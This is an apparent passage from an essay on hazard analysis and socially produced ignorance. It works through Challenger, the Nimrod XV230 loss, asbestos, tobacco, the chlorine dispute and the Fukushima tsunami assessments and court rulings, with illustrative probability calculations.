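The presidential commission that investigated the accident called the decision process flawed because the dispute never reached the senior officials. The hazard was an unknown known, in Aven's sense, for those officials.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and interviewed participants for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that Marshall's managers followed the reporting rules, and she rejects the popular account that they knowingly suppressed a warning to keep to the schedule. Thiokol had finally recommended a launch, so the managers regarded the matter as settled at their level. Vaughan also found that engineers had repeatedly analysed the O-ring damage since 1981. Each time they concluded that the joint still had enough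 margin, and the next flight seemed to confirm it. Thiokol's own engineers had accepted those conclusions before the last teleconference. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance.

Her objection is convincing about motive. It also changes the remedy, because replacing a few ruthless managers would not have stopped honest engineers from getting used to damage. But it doesn't weaken the commission's finding about the senior officials, who never had the chance to weigh the dispute because Marshall kept it at a lower level, whatever its reasons.

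Some of the relevant knowledge was in the records and nobody had put it together. Engineers had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights and found heat damage to O-rings on seven of them. All four of the coldest flights were among the seven. Only three of the 19 warmer flights were. If cold had nothing to do with the damage, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven would be

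C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.004

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k flights out of n. The argument in the teleconference dwelt on flights with damage, and among those alone the link with cold is hard to see, since one was at 75°F. The undamaged flights reveal it. The figure flatters the data a little, because someone who already knows the answer chose to compare the four coldest flights. And damage on earlier flights could not tell anyone exactly how a joint would behave in much colder weather.

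### Nimrod XV230: a hazard on the list

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in flight, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

A hot-air duct ran through a compartment low in the fuselage where fuel could collect. Manufacturers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added the permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil industry conference, in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that fuel could at any time have touched pipes at 400 degrees.

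Different people knew parts of this. Maintenance staff knew about leaks, but nobody analysed the trend. Leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Many in the military tolerated them because they thought safety depended on removing sources of ignition. That reasoning works only in a compartment without an ignition source, and this one contained a hot duct next to nine fuel couplings. The official Board of Inquiry found that the Ministry of Defence had failed for around two decades to fully recognise the risk from leaks, FlightGlobal reported.

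An airworthiness team gave a more general warning in 1998, when it reported that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as ever with fewer people and fewer working aircraft. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* records that officials dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". This is nearly a textbook case of what Rayner calls dismissal. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

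By then the ministry was having a safety case drawn up for the whole fleet. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, the ministry's project team did the last, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, listed as Hazard H73, was both open and unclassified.

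Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of the unfinished work at handover meetings in 2004. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, George Baber, who led the team, said it had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

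So BAE knew that it had not properly assessed H73, while its customer thought the analysis was complete. The hazard itself was numbered and listed in a file, so the missing fact was the state of its analysis. BAE's silence doesn't fit any of Rayner's four strategies well, because its staff were keeping the information from someone else. Displacement does describe the safety case as a whole, because people produced documents about the aircraft and lost sight of the aircraft itself, a practice Haddon-Cave calls "paper safety".

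They did so partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of flying. Thirty years is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fleet has a 3% chance each year of losing an aircraft in this way, and the years are independent, its chance of getting through 30 years without such a loss is

(1 − 0.03)³⁰ ≈ 0.40

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the review's point that someone who looked only at past incidents could have called Challenger safe the day before it was lost.

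### Are unknown knowns the cheapest to reduce?

An unknown known looks easy to reduce, because somebody already has the knowledge and the analysts only have to get it from them. The Nimrod loss seems to be a good example, since Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented it.

Anyone who looks back at a disaster for missed warnings already knows which hazard killed people. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was once we know it. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told how it ended judged that ending more likely than people who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had found a similar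 problem in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, where the signals that now seem clear had arrived among many that pointed elsewhere.

Reports of Nimrod fuel leaks had the same problem. From November 2006 crews had to report every leak, and more than 300 were recorded in the two years after the crash, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks*. That is about three a week, and the fleet kept flying without another such loss. The ministry had taken safety measures after the crash, so these leaks can't show how dangerous the earlier ones were. They do show that a manager could learn very little from a report of a single leak. The label "Open" was no more useful, since it applied to two-fifths of the hazards on the list.

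The warnings also concerned different sources of fuel. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next most likely source. He considered damage from a failed duct, the danger people might have inferred from XV227, much less likely than either. Someone who followed up only the leaks might have missed the probable source, although all three depended on the same hot duct.

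A fair estimate of cost has to include the warnings that lead nowhere. If investigating one warning costs c, and a share p of such warnings reveals a serious hazard, then finding one serious hazard costs on average

c / p

In an invented example where each investigation costs only £2,000 but one warning in 500 is serious, finding each serious hazard costs £1 million. That may still be worth spending to protect an aircraft and its crew. But it may be more than a laboratory test on a suspect component would cost, so unknown knowns are not always the cheapest hazards to find.

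Unknown knowns are easy to find when a rule can pick out the important information without hindsight. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association wants companies to separate normal variation from special variation, which needs immediate follow-up. Suppose the Nimrod fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. At the 1980 rate, analysts would expect about 5 leaks a year, with a typical random spread of √5, or about 2. At the 2000 rate, they would have counted 35. Chance can't plausibly explain that increase, although better reporting might explain part of it. Anyone who plotted the numbers could have seen the rise before the crash.

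A rule against signing a safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard remains open would have caught H73. A rule that senior officials must be told whenever a contractor advises against launching would have alerted them to the dispute over Challenger, though they might still have launched. Managers could follow either rule without guessing which warnings were correct.

Such rules are easy to write, but people have to follow them under pressure, and the Nimrod team did not follow the safety management plan it already had. BAE could have told its customer about the open hazards in one meeting. Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, counts the new Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, among the most significant results. The regulator was needed to make sure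 that people would report hazards, ask about them and check them in future.

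## Ignorance as a social product: nonknowledge and undone science

BAE's staff knew that Hazard H73 was still open and could have said so. Rayner uses the term "uncomfortable knowledge" for information that an organisation has but keeps out of its decisions. Often, though, nobody can report the missing fact because nobody has done the research to establish it. Other sociologists study this undone research and argue that people often create such gaps or keep them open.

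The bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck made an early version of the argument in 1935. He thought that training scientists to recognise certain patterns also makes them unable to see whatever contradicts those patterns. *Why Science Does Not Know* (Wehling, 2021) reports that scholars neglected Fleck's point for decades and returned to the subject in the 1980s, after pollution and damage to the ozone layer had made scientists' ignorance a public concern.

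### Smithson's tree

The psychologist Michael Smithson published a taxonomy of ignorance in 1989. As he restates his definition in *Ignorance* (2022), A is ignorant from B's viewpoint if A doesn't share, or seems unaware of, an idea that B considers valid or possibly valid. A and B may be the same person, and B may be wrong. *Drowning in Data*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes neighbourhoods beside oil refineries where each side is ignorant from the other's viewpoint, because officials insist that the chemicals in the air do no harm and residents are sure they know better.

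Smithson first divides ignorance into error and irrelevance. Error means lacking knowledge or holding a false belief, and irrelevance means ignoring something. Bammer and Smithson (2008), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, explain the split by how people respond to a fact that doesn't fit their worldview. They can accept the fact, if only by admitting that they don't understand it, or they can declare that it doesn't matter. The table applies the main branches to a hypothetical study of the air near a refinery.

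| Branch | Meaning | In the air study |
|---|---|---|
| Error: confusion | Mistaking one thing for another | The analysts take one gas for another |
| Error: inaccuracy | Misjudging an amount | They estimate half the true emissions |
| Error: absence | Missing information | Nobody has sampled the air at night |
| Error: uncertainty | Partial information | The fumes travel "300 to 500 metres" |
| Irrelevance: untopicality | People see no need to know | The study uses yearly averages, so nobody asks about short bursts |
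| Irrelevance: taboo | People must not know or ask | Staff may not discuss leaks with outsiders |
| Irrelevance: undecidability | Nobody can settle whether it is true | Whether the refinery caused one resident's cancer, if no test could ever tell |

Hazard analysts have routines for error, such as putting margins around a figure or listing missing data. They have few for irrelevance, because the questions they exclude from a study don't appear in the report. Untopicality can look like good practice, since every study needs a boundary. Taboo is harder to investigate, because people who are not allowed to ask about a subject may also be reluctant to say so. Kempner et al. (2011) asked working scientists directly which questions or methods they avoid.

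### Gross on how unknowns change

The sociologist Matthias Gross complains in *The unknown in process* that tree-like taxonomies don't connect the unknowns on different branches. Gross (2007) instead describes how one kind turns into another over time. He uses four terms:

- Nescience is a lack of knowledge that people are unaware of. It is an unknown unknown and makes surprise possible.
- Ignorance is a lack of knowledge that people are aware of. Gross's use is narrower than Smithson's, which also covers people who have no idea that they are wrong.
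- Nonknowledge is ignorance that people have specified well enough to remove, at least in principle.
- Negative knowledge is knowledge about what people cannot know or do not want to pursue.

CFCs, Wynne's example of ignorance, went through several of these stages. Chemists first made the gases at the end of the 1920s, and people praised them for their stability, which made them look safe but also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere. The first stage was nescience. Wehling notes that some risk assessment preceded mass production in the 1930s, but those assessors, like their successors in the 1960s, overlooked the stratosphere.

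In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. This turned nescience into nonknowledge, because researchers now had a specific question to test. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring far more than anyone had predicted. For a while researchers knew only that something important was missing from their models, which is ignorance in Gross's sense. They traced the gap to chemical reactions on ice clouds and confirmed these within a few years. Gross's *Don't mind the knowledge gap* argues more generally that nonknowledge often arises partway through a process, and that resolving it usually creates more.

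Writers disagree about what "negative knowledge" means. Smithson takes it to mean knowledge of what we cannot know, such as what his father, who died when Smithson was 11, would have thought of his career. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) takes Gross to mean knowledge that people consider dangerous or not worth pursuing. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, whose own definition covers both. A safety reviewer should keep the two apart because only the second kind can be reconsidered, as when a committee decides to fund a question it had judged not worth the money.

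### Wehling's three dimensions

Peter Wehling proposed asking three separate questions about any unknown. Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues (2010), in *Scientific Nonknowledge and Its Political Dynamics*, a paper he co-wrote, set them out:

- Awareness: do people know that they don't know?
- Intention: how far did somebody choose not to know?
- Permanence: can people find out later, or never?

Rumsfeld's definitions concern awareness, and permanence resembles Walker and colleagues' distinction between reducible and irreducible ignorance. Wynne's indeterminacy would often fall near the permanent end. Intention is the new element. It ranges from unintended gaps to a deliberate refusal to learn something, but Böschen and colleagues think the cases in between matter more, in which researchers lack interest or stick to an unsuitable routine. The project managers in the flight-trial example belong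 in this middle range, since they didn't hide the missing specifications but never followed them up.

People with different interests may answer the three questions differently. If researchers find no evidence that a genetically modified plant is harmful, one side may conclude that it is harmless and the other that the harm is an unknown unknown. Böschen and colleagues call these readings contradictory but equally reasonable. That goes too far, because finding no harm is stronger evidence of safety when the search was thorough.

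### Undone science and the chlorine dispute

Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups think could benefit society, but that nobody funds or completes. They argue that powerful groups set the agenda for public and private research funding, so scientists tend to study what those groups care about. They call this only a tendency because funders differ, elites disagree and some projects cost little.

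One of their cases is a dispute in the early 1990s over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes. Jeff Howard, one of the co-authors, studied documents and interviewed 27 people, including regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists. There are thousands of chlorinated chemicals, including well-known pollutants such as the pesticide DDT. Environmental and health advocates wanted governments to presume that the whole class was dangerous, and wanted industry to give up most uses of chlorine. In 1992 the International Joint Commission, which advises the United States and Canada, also called for treating the chemicals as a class.

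Regulators, by contrast, restricted a chemical only after someone had shown that specific chemical to be harmful. The industry defended this approach, and Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council insisted on examining each product's physical and chemical properties before drawing conclusions about it.

The critics answered that nobody could ever finish the job. Counting by-products and breakdown products, there were tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands of substances. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 50,000 and that regulators can test 100 a year. They will need 500 years. The commission also argued that nobody could precisely predict or control the mixtures that production creates, and the 50,000 substances form

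50,000 × 49,999 / 2 ≈ 1.25 billion

pairs. Frickel and colleagues therefore call this research undoable as well as undone. More money would speed up the tests but would not come close to completing them.

A second gap in the dispute concerned alternatives without chlorine, which had received much less attention than the chlorinated products that industry had systematically developed for a century. A source inside the commission who opposed its recommendation told Howard that society could live without chlorine but wouldn't, because "we're kind of, in a way, captives of our past". The advocates' plan would also have left a gap, because someone would still have had to identify the chlorinated chemicals that were essential and safe.

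The arithmetic supports the critics on testing, but it doesn't show that an untested substance is harmful, and Lienhart was right that members of a chemical class can behave differently. The underlying disagreement was about who should bear the consequences of not knowing. These fall on people who live near the lakes if regulators wait for proof, and on manufacturers and their customers if regulators presume danger. Howard's interviews explain how this dispute worked, but Frickel and colleagues say that their four cases can't establish how common undone science is in other fields.

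A current dispute in Louisiana is about air monitoring, which is much cheaper than testing a whole class of chemicals. Researchers have concluded that ethylene oxide, chloroprene and formaldehyde account for most of the cancer risk in one industrial area, yet the state monitors none of them, according to Floodlight's *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air*. An environmental group won a federal grant to monitor the air in 27 communities, but had equipped only four when the Trump administration cancelled the grant. Floodlight also reports that a 2024 state law, which an industry association helped to draft, restricts how regulators can use measurements that communities collect themselves. On Wehling's scale of intention, this ignorance is much more deliberate than a lack of interest.

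Residents near industrial plants have collected air samples in buckets. *Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) suggests that if scientists took these samples seriously, they might study the effects of repeated spikes in pollution, which a study of yearly averages cannot examine.

Wehling says that undone science is usually a known unknown. That is true for the groups that ask for the research, but other affected people may be unaware of the gap. Undark (2020) describes residents of Avalon, near Pittsburgh, who raised children for decades without being able to know about the undone science that affected them.

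### Tobacco and agnotology

The historian Robert Proctor introduced the term agnotology, for the study of why people do not know things, in a 1995 book on cancer and popularized it with a volume he co-edited in 2008. He applied it to gaps in knowledge that arise from selective attention, ignorance that people create strategically, and "virtuous" ignorance, where people decline to seek knowledge that might be biased or undesirable. Wehling observes that researchers in agnotology have studied almost only strategic ignorance.

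Tobacco is the standard example. Research had already linked smoking to lung cancer, but from the 1950s to the 1990s cigarette companies tried to make people doubt the findings by calling the evidence uncertain, unproven or flawed.

The difference affects the remedy. Residents who want measurements of their air need new research, but in the tobacco case a call for more research could be a way to delay. In January 1954 the American companies promised, in a statement placed in hundreds of newspapers, to help pay for research into smoking and health, although studies had already linked cigarettes to lung cancer. A reviewer who hears that "more research is needed" should ask what has already been found and who benefits from waiting.

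### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Böschen and colleagues list asbestos and CFCs among the worst cases of scientists failing to recognise a technology's consequences in time. However, people outside research had warned about asbestos very early.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. In 1906 the physician Montague Murray told a government committee about a patient who had died with scarred lungs and who had said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray added that he had heard factories were now taking trouble to control the dust, and the committee did not add the disease to those for which workers could claim compensation. A systematic study came only in 1930, when two government investigators, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, reported scarred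 lungs in about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined. Rules on dust followed in 1931.

The scarring, called asbestosis, was only one of the dangers. In 1935 doctors in Britain and the United States described patients who had both asbestosis and lung cancer, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found about ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a British factory. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and colleagues linked asbestos in South Africa to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Some of their patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines. Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 1999, a century after Deane's report.

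In Gross's terms, the three diseases were at different stages on any given date:

| Disease | 1906 | 1935 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Nonknowledge | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Lung cancer | Nescience | Nonknowledge | Knowledge |
| Mesothelioma | Nescience | Nescience | Knowledge |

"Asbestos" is therefore too broad an entry for any of these taxonomies. Officials in 1906 could have had workers examined, as Merewether and Price later did, but they could not have ordered a study of a link to mesothelioma that nobody suspected.

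Smithson's tree helps explain the delay over asbestosis. The information was absent, which Smithson classes as error, but the committee also had reason to treat the question as untopical if factories were already dealing with the dust. Nothing suggests that the committee wanted to hide a danger.

Intention is much clearer in a later American episode. In 1936 asbestos companies began to fund animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they control publication. In 1943 the laboratory's director reported tumours in many of the mice, a result he considered preliminary. The companies insisted that the report published in 1951 leave out cancer. Cancer had become a taboo subject in Smithson's sense, and Proctor would call the resulting ignorance strategic.

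The concept of undone science does not fully fit the early period. Its definition calls for a movement or organisation that asks for research, but here an inspector and a doctor raised the alarm. Murray's patient could hardly have organised a movement of colleagues when nine of them had died. The concept can therefore miss people whom a hazard has killed or who don't know what is making them ill.

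### Whose questions went unasked?

All this classification happened after the event. An analyst can learn from Smithson's tree that a hazard may be missing because of a taboo, but not which hazard. Bammer and Smithson say that people recognise unknown unknowns only in hindsight. Most complaints about dust don't lead to the discovery of a new disease, so an analyst can't assume that each one points to another hazard like asbestos.

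Sociologists can reply that even if the taxonomies can't name the hazard, they direct attention to people. Bammer and Smithson, in *Uncertainty and Risk*, recall that many people believed all users of illegal drugs came from dysfunctional homes, until ordinary parents began to speak publicly about their children. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases that researchers had neglected until patient associations campaigned for attention. An analyst can ask who is exposed to a hazard, whether anybody has asked them about it, who pays for the research and who decides what gets published. In 1906, the first two questions would have led an analyst to the people in the asbestos workrooms.

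Böschen and colleagues add questions about methods, such as how long researchers watched before they declared something harmless, and over how large an area. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure. Suppose that a ten-year study has only a 5% chance of detecting such a disease, and that an analyst starts with a probability of 1/2 that the dust causes it. By the formula used earlier for Rumsfeld's missing evidence, a study that finds nothing lowers this to

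(1 − 0.05) / (2 − 0.05) ≈ 0.49

so it hardly counts as evidence of safety. An analyst can work this out for slow diseases in general without having heard of mesothelioma.

The reply is convincing for asbestosis, because workers and an inspector already had the relevant experience. It is weaker for CFCs. In the 1930s nobody had yet suffered from a thinner ozone layer, so there was no affected group whose question the chemists had overlooked.

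## Fukushima Daiichi: was the tsunami beyond assumption?

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors lost their cooling, the fuel overheated, and hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings. Many people in Japan called the tsunami *soteigai*, "beyond what was assumed". The wave was higher than the one TEPCO had designed the plant to withstand, so the word is accurate in that sense. But people also use it to mean that nobody could reasonably have expected such a wave, and inquiries and courts have disagreed about that.

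### Who knew what, and when

Reactor units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above a reference level near mean sea level at the port of Onahama, and the seawater intake pumps stood at 4 metres. Engineers measured the wave heights from the same level. Most of the recorded history comes from two judgments: the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022) and the Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment in a shareholder suit, published by Courts of Japan.

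| Date | What people knew | Who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | TEPCO designs for a wave of about 3.1 m, the height of the 1960 Chilean tsunami at Onahama | TEPCO and the licensing authorities |
| 2001 | Sand layers show that the Jogan tsunami of 869 flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, and that similar tsunamis came every 800 to 1,100 years | Geologists, who published it |
| February 2002 | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers leads to a design height of 5.7 m | TEPCO and the regulator |
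| July 2002 | A government committee warns that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | Anyone who read its assessment |
| February 2008 | A rough calculation gives 7.7 m or more | TEPCO's top managers, in slides at a meeting |
| Spring 2008 | A detailed calculation gives up to 15.707 m | TEPCO's tsunami engineers, and from June the deputy head of its nuclear division |
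| Late 2008 | A model of the Jogan earthquake gives about 9 m | TEPCO's engineers |
| February 2009 | New seabed and tide data raise the design height to 6.1 m, and a manager mentions that some people expect about 14 m | TEPCO's top managers |
| June 2009 | A geologist asks why TEPCO has left out the Jogan earthquake | The regulator's expert panel |
| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO reports the 15.7 m figure | The regulator |
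| 11 March 2011 | The flood reaches 14 to 15 m | Everyone |

The design height of 5.7 metres and the flood height also appear in slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste.

The wave calculated in 2008 was very different from the tsunami of 2011, although their heights in the table are almost identical. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres only at the southern edge of the site. In front of Units 1 to 4 it reached 9.3 metres, below the ground they stood on. Water would have come in from the south-east and stood 2.0 to 2.6 metres deep around Unit 4. The 2011 tsunami came over the east side as well, covered almost the whole site and stood up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings.

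The Jogan research gives TEPCO's critics less support than people often suppose. It showed that huge tsunamis had struck that coast, but TEPCO used it to calculate a wave of about 9 metres, which would have flooded the seawater pumps without reaching the reactor buildings. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state could not have foreseen that an earthquake of Jogan's size would send a wave over the site, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024). The 2002 assessment is therefore more important to the argument.

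### How good was the 2002 assessment?

A tsunami earthquake raises a larger tsunami than its shaking would suggest. The government's Earthquake Research Committee counted three along the Japan Trench in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None had started off Fukushima. But the committee thought the boundary between the plates had the same structure all along the trench, so it assumed that the next one could start anywhere. If such earthquakes occur at random at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in 30 years is

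1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 0.20

TEPCO's defenders have good reasons to call this figure uncertain. Some researchers placed the 1611 earthquake off Hokkaido, and one suggested that an undersea landslide had caused the tsunami. Excluding that earthquake lowers the probability to about 14%. The Cabinet Office's disaster staff would have preferred the government not to publish the assessment, and they had a warning about the limited data added to its preface. In 2003 the government's earthquake research headquarters rated the assessment's reliability C, or "somewhat low", on both where such an earthquake would happen and how probable it was. In 2006 the national disaster council excluded earthquakes off Fukushima from its planning, although some members objected.

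The Tokyo High Court counted all this against the assessment. But a low grade for reliability means that the true probability could be higher or lower than the estimate, not that the danger was small. When civil engineers surveyed experts in 2004, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that none would happen off Fukushima.

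The government committee estimated a chance of about 6% over 30 years of a tsunami earthquake in any particular 200-kilometre stretch of the trench, or about 1 in 500 a year. In 2004 TEPCO's consultants put the yearly probability of a 10-metre wave at Unit 4 slightly below 1 in 100,000, about 200 times lower. They gave the committee's view a weight of one half, but that explains only a factor of two. The rest of the difference must come from their other assumptions, such as how high a wave each earthquake would send to the plant. In a second study, which TEPCO ordered in 2009 and received just after the accident, the same consultants put the probability slightly below 1 in 10,000. Their estimate had risen about tenfold, so the background knowledge behind the first figure was weak.

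### A calculation sent for review

On 10 June 2008 TEPCO's tsunami engineers presented the 15.7-metre result to the deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him that a wall alone would have to rise about 10 metres above the 10-metre-high ground to keep the water out. An offshore breakwater could reduce the wall to about 3 metres. They conceded that the 2002 assessment gave no clear basis for its conclusion, but said that the conclusion could not be ruled out on seismological grounds and that the regulator's experts wanted companies to use it.

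By early August he had decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment, and to base the plant's defences on the result. TEPCO's defenders are therefore right that the 15.7 metres was a trial calculation that the company had referred to experts, and a review was a reasonable way to deal with a disputed assumption. But TEPCO expected the review to take about three years and built no protection against a wave over 10 metres in the meantime.

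Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant further south, acted sooner than TEPCO. It agreed to TEPCO's plan for the review, though someone at one of its internal meetings asked whether such a delay was acceptable. By September 2009 it had built an embankment and fitted waterproof doors and shutters. The High Court considered the waterproofing inadequate because the company had not worked out what the doors would have to withstand. Even so, the work shows that a company could take partial precautions while the experts were still arguing.

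### What the inquiries concluded

TEPCO's in-house investigators blamed the huge tsunami (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Commission investigating Fukushima concludes accident was “man-made” disaster*, 2012). NAIIC, the commission appointed by Japan's parliament, disagreed. It concluded in July 2012 that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (quoted in Banks, *The Fukushima accident*, 2012). It called the accident "clearly 'manmade'" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO (beSpacific, *Report*). The commission also reported that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.

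The International Atomic Energy Agency was more restrained than the commission. In its 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, Director General Yukiya Amano wrote that a major factor in the accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that its nuclear plants were so safe that an accident of this size was unthinkable. The agency also criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures while the review went on. This criticism is easier to defend than the commission's broader verdict because it doesn't depend on whether the 2002 assessment was right. TEPCO knew that the assessment might be right and that, if it was, the consequences could be severe.

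### Three sets of court cases

Residents sued the state for failing to order TEPCO to protect the plant. By June 2022, lower courts had decided 23 damages suits. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they found both the state and TEPCO negligent in 12 and ordered only TEPCO to pay in the other 11. Jiji Press' *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021) reports that the Tokyo High Court cleared the state a few months after the Sendai High Court found it liable.

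On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state, with Justice Mamoru Miura dissenting. The majority reasoned that if the minister had acted on the 2002 assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall against the wave calculated in 2008. That wall would have protected mainly the south-east side, so the real tsunami would probably have flooded the plant anyway. The majority therefore found no causal link between the state's inaction and the accident. It did not decide whether the minister could have foreseen a wave over 10 metres, so the ruling does not show that the tsunami was unforeseeable. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who agreed with the majority, added that it was hard not to feel that TEPCO and the state had both been excessively slow.

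Prosecutors declined to charge three former TEPCO executives, but a citizens' review panel forced an indictment, and court-appointed lawyers brought the criminal case in 2016. They alleged negligence that led to 13 injuries and to the deaths of 44 people, mostly during long and difficult evacuations. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. In *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (2023), the criminal law scholar Masahide Maeda calls the case borderline. One of the three, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in October 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, on 5 March 2025, and those acquittals became final on 11 March (The Japan Times, 2025).

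In *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), the Supreme Court of Japan accepted that the 2002 assessment did not make the executives aware of a "realistic possibility" of a wave over 10 metres. Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution had overlooked a better argument. He thought TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre figure to the state promptly, but it waited more than two years and ten months. If the state had then ordered protective work, the law on regular inspections would have required each reactor to shut down within 13 months, and the reactors could not have restarted until the work was finished. Kusano thought this might have prevented the deaths and injuries, though he was unsure whether the state would have given the order.

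In the third case, TEPCO's shareholders sued on the company's behalf. On 13 July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. It found that they "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025), but the shareholders could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

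### Foreseeable to a judge or to a risk analyst

The High Court considered it enough for the executives to have foreseen a tsunami slightly over 10 metres, smaller than the real one, because a wave of that height could have flooded the electrical equipment. But it set a high standard for the evidence behind that foresight. It reasoned that if such a wave might arrive at any time, the only responsible order was to shut the plant down, since building defences would take years. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including people worried mainly about electricity supply.

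The criminal courts reasoned similarly. The prosecuting lawyers could not prove that TEPCO would have finished a seawall or other protection in time, so shutting down the plant was the only remaining measure that could have prevented the accident. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), Maeda explains that Japanese courts consider the duty to foresee harm and the duty to avoid it together, case by case.

A risk analyst doesn't need to choose one measure in advance or decide whether the wave was "foreseeable". She can multiply the probability of the accident by the loss and compare the result with the cost of each precaution. The High Court noted that TEPCO would have had to stop the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant too, and that the two plants covered about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. That was roughly 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Fuel for replacement power would have cost at least 6.3 yen more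 per kilowatt-hour, or more than 400 billion yen a year. If the loss is 13.3 trillion yen, a shutdown pays for itself only if the yearly probability of the accident is above

400 billion / 13.3 trillion ≈ 0.03

or 3%. None of the estimates was that high. But at a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is still about 1.3 billion yen a year, so the analyst would recommend any effective precaution that cost less than that. At 1 in 500 the limit rises to about 27 billion yen. The calculation is rough, because 13.3 trillion yen was only TEPCO's own bill and leaves out the deaths, and because a precaution has to work to be worth its price.

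On these figures, the courts could be right that the executives had no duty to close the plant, and the IAEA could also be right that they should have taken interim measures. The High Court considered waterproofing the buildings without a seawall, but held that before the accident nobody would have relied on that alone against water 3 to 5 metres deep. That answers the claim that waterproofing would certainly have prevented the accident. An analyst would still value a precaution that halved the chance of losing all power, while a court may give it no weight if nobody can show it would have changed the outcome.

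### The rupture, the power and the wave

The earthquake itself was the most surprising part. The 2002 committee expected a rupture about 200 kilometres long and 50 wide, with a tsunami magnitude (a measure based on wave heights) of 8.2. The actual rupture joined several sections of the fault and was about 450 kilometres long and 200 wide, with a tsunami magnitude of 9.1. Energy grows about thirtyfold with each unit of magnitude, so Justice Kanno put the energy released at more than 20 times what the committee had expected.

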